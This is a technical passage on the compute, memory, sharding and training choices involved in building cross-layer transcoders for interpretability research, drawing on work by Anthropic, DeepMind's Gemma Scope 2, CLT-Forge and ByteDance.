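Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with a total of 300,000 to 10 million latents across all layers on an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest run on the research model used about 3 billion tokens and left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 88 latents active per token. The largest run on Haiku used about 16 billion tokens and left 21.7% unexplained, with 235 active per token.

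They didn't publish the compute for these runs, but they estimated what similar ones would take on Google's open models.

| Language model | Latents | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

At $2.50 an hour, the larger run would cost less than $10,000. Memory is the bigger obstacle. By the block count, that CLT has about 400 billion parameters. Storing each parameter with its gradient and Adam's averages takes 16 bytes, so the CLT needs more than 75 H100s before loading any data.

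The appendix on implementation describes a set-up much like the one for a large SAE. Anthropic stored the activations on a distributed file system, shuffled them token by token and split the latents across accelerators, which combine their partial predictions with an all-reduce. Each accelerator uses a fixed share of its memory for parameters, so it does as much arithmetic as it would for single-layer transcoders. But its latents write to many layers, so it sends $L$ times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise spending more time optimising network operations.

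Their CLTs used dense multiplication. A dense training step needs two multiplications for each encoder block and three for each decoder block, or 1,105 for 26 layers. With sparse kernels, only the 26 forward multiplications in the encoder stay dense, so the arithmetic could fall about 42-fold, compared with fivefold for a single-layer SAE counted the same way. (Ameisen and colleagues' own estimate is more cautious, at up to half the number of layers.)

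The network would then become the bottleneck, as they expected. If an accelerator holds 4 billion parameters of the CLT for Gemma 2 2B, dense arithmetic takes about 48 microseconds per token and the all-reduce about 5, at the speeds assumed earlier. Sparse kernels would cut the dense part of the arithmetic to about 1 microsecond, so the accelerators would have to wait for the all-reduce.

To remedy this, Ameisen and colleagues proposed a layout in which accelerators exchange active latents instead of partial predictions. They did not build it, but ByteDance later used it on 128 GPUs. Exchanging 100 active latents takes about 600 bytes per token, compared with 120,000 bytes for the partial predictions for 26 layers. The layout helps less inside one machine, where links are fast. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that it raised utilization from 40% to 47.8% on four GPUs.

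Even without these optimisations, Anthropic's CLTs matched single-layer transcoders that used the same training compute on some measures and beat them on others, because they needed far fewer latents. However, a CLT can hide steps the model takes. On a prompt about capitals, the single-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through the layers, while the CLT collapsed the Copenhagen chain into latents at layer 1.

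### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind had deprioritized fundamental SAE research by the time it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, but the new suite involved 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues trained more than a trillion parameters in total, equivalent to over a hundred dictionaries the size of the example run's. Most of the models cover a single layer, but two kinds span several.

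| Design | Gemma 3 models | Layers covered | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 4 | 65,536 to 1,048,576 |
| CLT | 270M, 1B | all | 262,144 or 524,288 |

McDougall and colleagues don't say why they stopped at the 1B model for CLTs, but they stress that a CLT's parameters and naive arithmetic grow with the square of the number of layers. A crosscoder on four layers needs 10 decoder blocks, whatever the depth of the model, while a CLT on all 62 layers of the 27B model would need 1,953. The 27B model's activations are also nearly five times as wide as the 1B model's. A CLT on the 27B model would therefore have about ten times as many parameters as one on the 1B model with the same total number of latents, or 25 times as many with the same number per layer.

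The technical paper describes several measures to contain the cost. The team split the decoders across many chips and divided the batch as little as possible, which avoids an all-reduce of the huge gradients. It also started the multi-layer models from SAEs and transcoders that it had already trained, because single-layer models train faster and are easier to run in parallel. Simply joining them would have filled the dictionary with copies of the same concepts, so the team selected latents in order of depth:

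1. It took the first latents from the earliest layer's dictionary. DeepMind's training method, called Matryoshka, tends to put the most important latents first.
2. For each latent it took, it crossed off the most similar latent in each later dictionary.
3. It moved to the next layer and chose from the latents that remained.

The combined model starts with too many active latents, so its L0 target begins high and falls over 50,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. In a crosscoder started this way, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that much of the final dictionary came from the single-layer dictionaries.

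The paper gives conflicting accounts of sparse kernels. According to its introduction, they make the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to $L$ instead of $L^2$. According to an appendix, multi-layer models were typically trained with BatchTopK, to make use of the kernels, and then converted to JumpReLU. But the same appendix describes the BatchTopK work as an experiment and the release as JumpReLU only, so it is unclear how much the released models benefited from the kernels.

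The appendix explains how to select latents on a split dictionary without communication between chips. With BatchTopK on $S$ chips, each chip selects $1/S$ of the batch's active latents from its own part of the dictionary. Because this quota covers the whole batch, individual tokens and layers can still use more or fewer latents. The drawback is that latents on different chips never compete directly.

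*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends DeepMind's single-layer transcoders, rather than its CLTs, as the default tool for tracing circuits. The single-layer transcoders exist for every layer of every model.

### Training a CLT on one machine

Draye and colleagues built CLT-Forge, an open library that made CLTs practical for academic groups. They used it to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 307 million tokens, which took about 17.5 hours on eight H100s. This CLT has 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers, or 1,048,576 in total. That is the same number as in the example run, but the CLT has roughly 20 billion parameters, compared with the example run's 8.6 billion. Each GPU holds a slice of the latents, as in a sharded SAE.

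The library can store activations as 8-bit integers with one scale per layer, then compress the files with zstd, a general-purpose compressor. Together these steps reduced storage by a reported factor of up to 3.6. The cache for the Llama run reportedly shrank from about 20 TB to 4 TB, but that fivefold reduction exceeds the reported maximum, and the uncompressed cache should take up 39 TB for 300 million tokens with two 16-bit vectors per layer. With a 3.6-fold reduction, a similar run would need about 11 TB.

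The 8-bit format introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If this is a fraction of the squared norm, it exceeds the entire fraction that Anthropic's best CLT on the 18-layer model left unexplained. If it is a fraction of the norm, the squared error is 1.6%. Standardizing each coordinate before rounding helped in Yeung's tests on SAEs and would be easy to try here.

CLT-Forge trains with JumpReLU, so L0 starts high and falls. The program monitors L0 and switches from dense to sparse decoding once sparse is faster. With dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activations, the switch came at about 100 active latents, which the Llama run reached within the first third of training. With dictionaries eight times as wide, it came only at about 20.

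Sharing decoder weights between latents would save memory as well as time. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe "incremental" CLTs, in which all latents that write to a layer share that layer's decoder. These can use as little arithmetic as single-layer transcoders. On GPT-2 they performed about as well as single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. With a direct linear connection added from each MLP's input to its output, they matched ordinary CLTs.

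### One TopK budget for all layers

Some layers are much harder for a CLT to predict than others, so Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance apply TopK across all layers together instead of keeping $k$ latents at each one. They rank all of a token's latents across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and keep the top 360. Each latent's score is its pre-activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, so latents that write more strongly rank higher. The trained CLT uses about 14 latents at layer 16 and fewer than one at the last layer.

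| Activation function | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK, shared budget | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Sharing the budget improves reconstruction only slightly. Using TopK instead of JumpReLU brings a larger benefit. With 32,768 latents per layer, these CLTs have about 94 billion parameters. If the dead latents are spread evenly over the layers, JumpReLU wasted nearly 40 billion of those parameters. It also missed its target of 360 active latents, and Zhuo and colleagues had to repeat runs to find a workable penalty. TopK also lets sparse decoding run from the start, without CLT-Forge's monitoring and switching.

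The JumpReLU result may partly reflect tuning. In the GPT-2 tests that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed more tuning than TopK.

### Which single-layer methods carry over

The AuxK loss works across several layers with almost no changes. Zhuo and colleagues keep OpenAI's weight of 1/32 and select dead latents from all layers together. Scaling activations to a standard length also works, provided each layer has its own scale.

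Shuffling works the same way but takes far more memory. Each token in the ByteDance run has 72 vectors, or 590 kilobytes at 16 bits, so a buffer of a million tokens would need 590 GB. Zhuo and colleagues used a buffer of 163,840 tokens and kept at most 512 random tokens from each sequence. This cap improves mixing but requires more forward passes. They generated activations during training because storing them for all 3.2 billion tokens would have taken about 1.9 petabytes.

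Evidence on whether CLTs need shuffled activations is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse without shuffling, while Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that omitting it made training less stable but had little effect on the final model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath used GPT-2 and a small Llama model. If activations from the same context are more alike in larger models, as the sceptic in the earlier debate suggested, that could explain the difference.

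Tied initialization doesn't transfer directly to a CLT because the encoder reads MLP inputs while the decoders predict MLP outputs, often many layers later. Anthropic and ByteDance both initialize the encoder and decoders with independent random values. Replacing BatchTopK with fixed thresholds after training is also riskier for a CLT. In ByteDance's tests, this reduced the number of active latents from 360 to 289 and raised unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%, because the thresholds for rare latents were too high.

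Low precision also needs more care. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that 16-bit parameters worked well, but that training generally became unstable unless Adam's moving averages stayed at 32 bits with stochastic rounding. In some cases 8-bit averages were enough, so a team short of memory can test them on a small CLT first.
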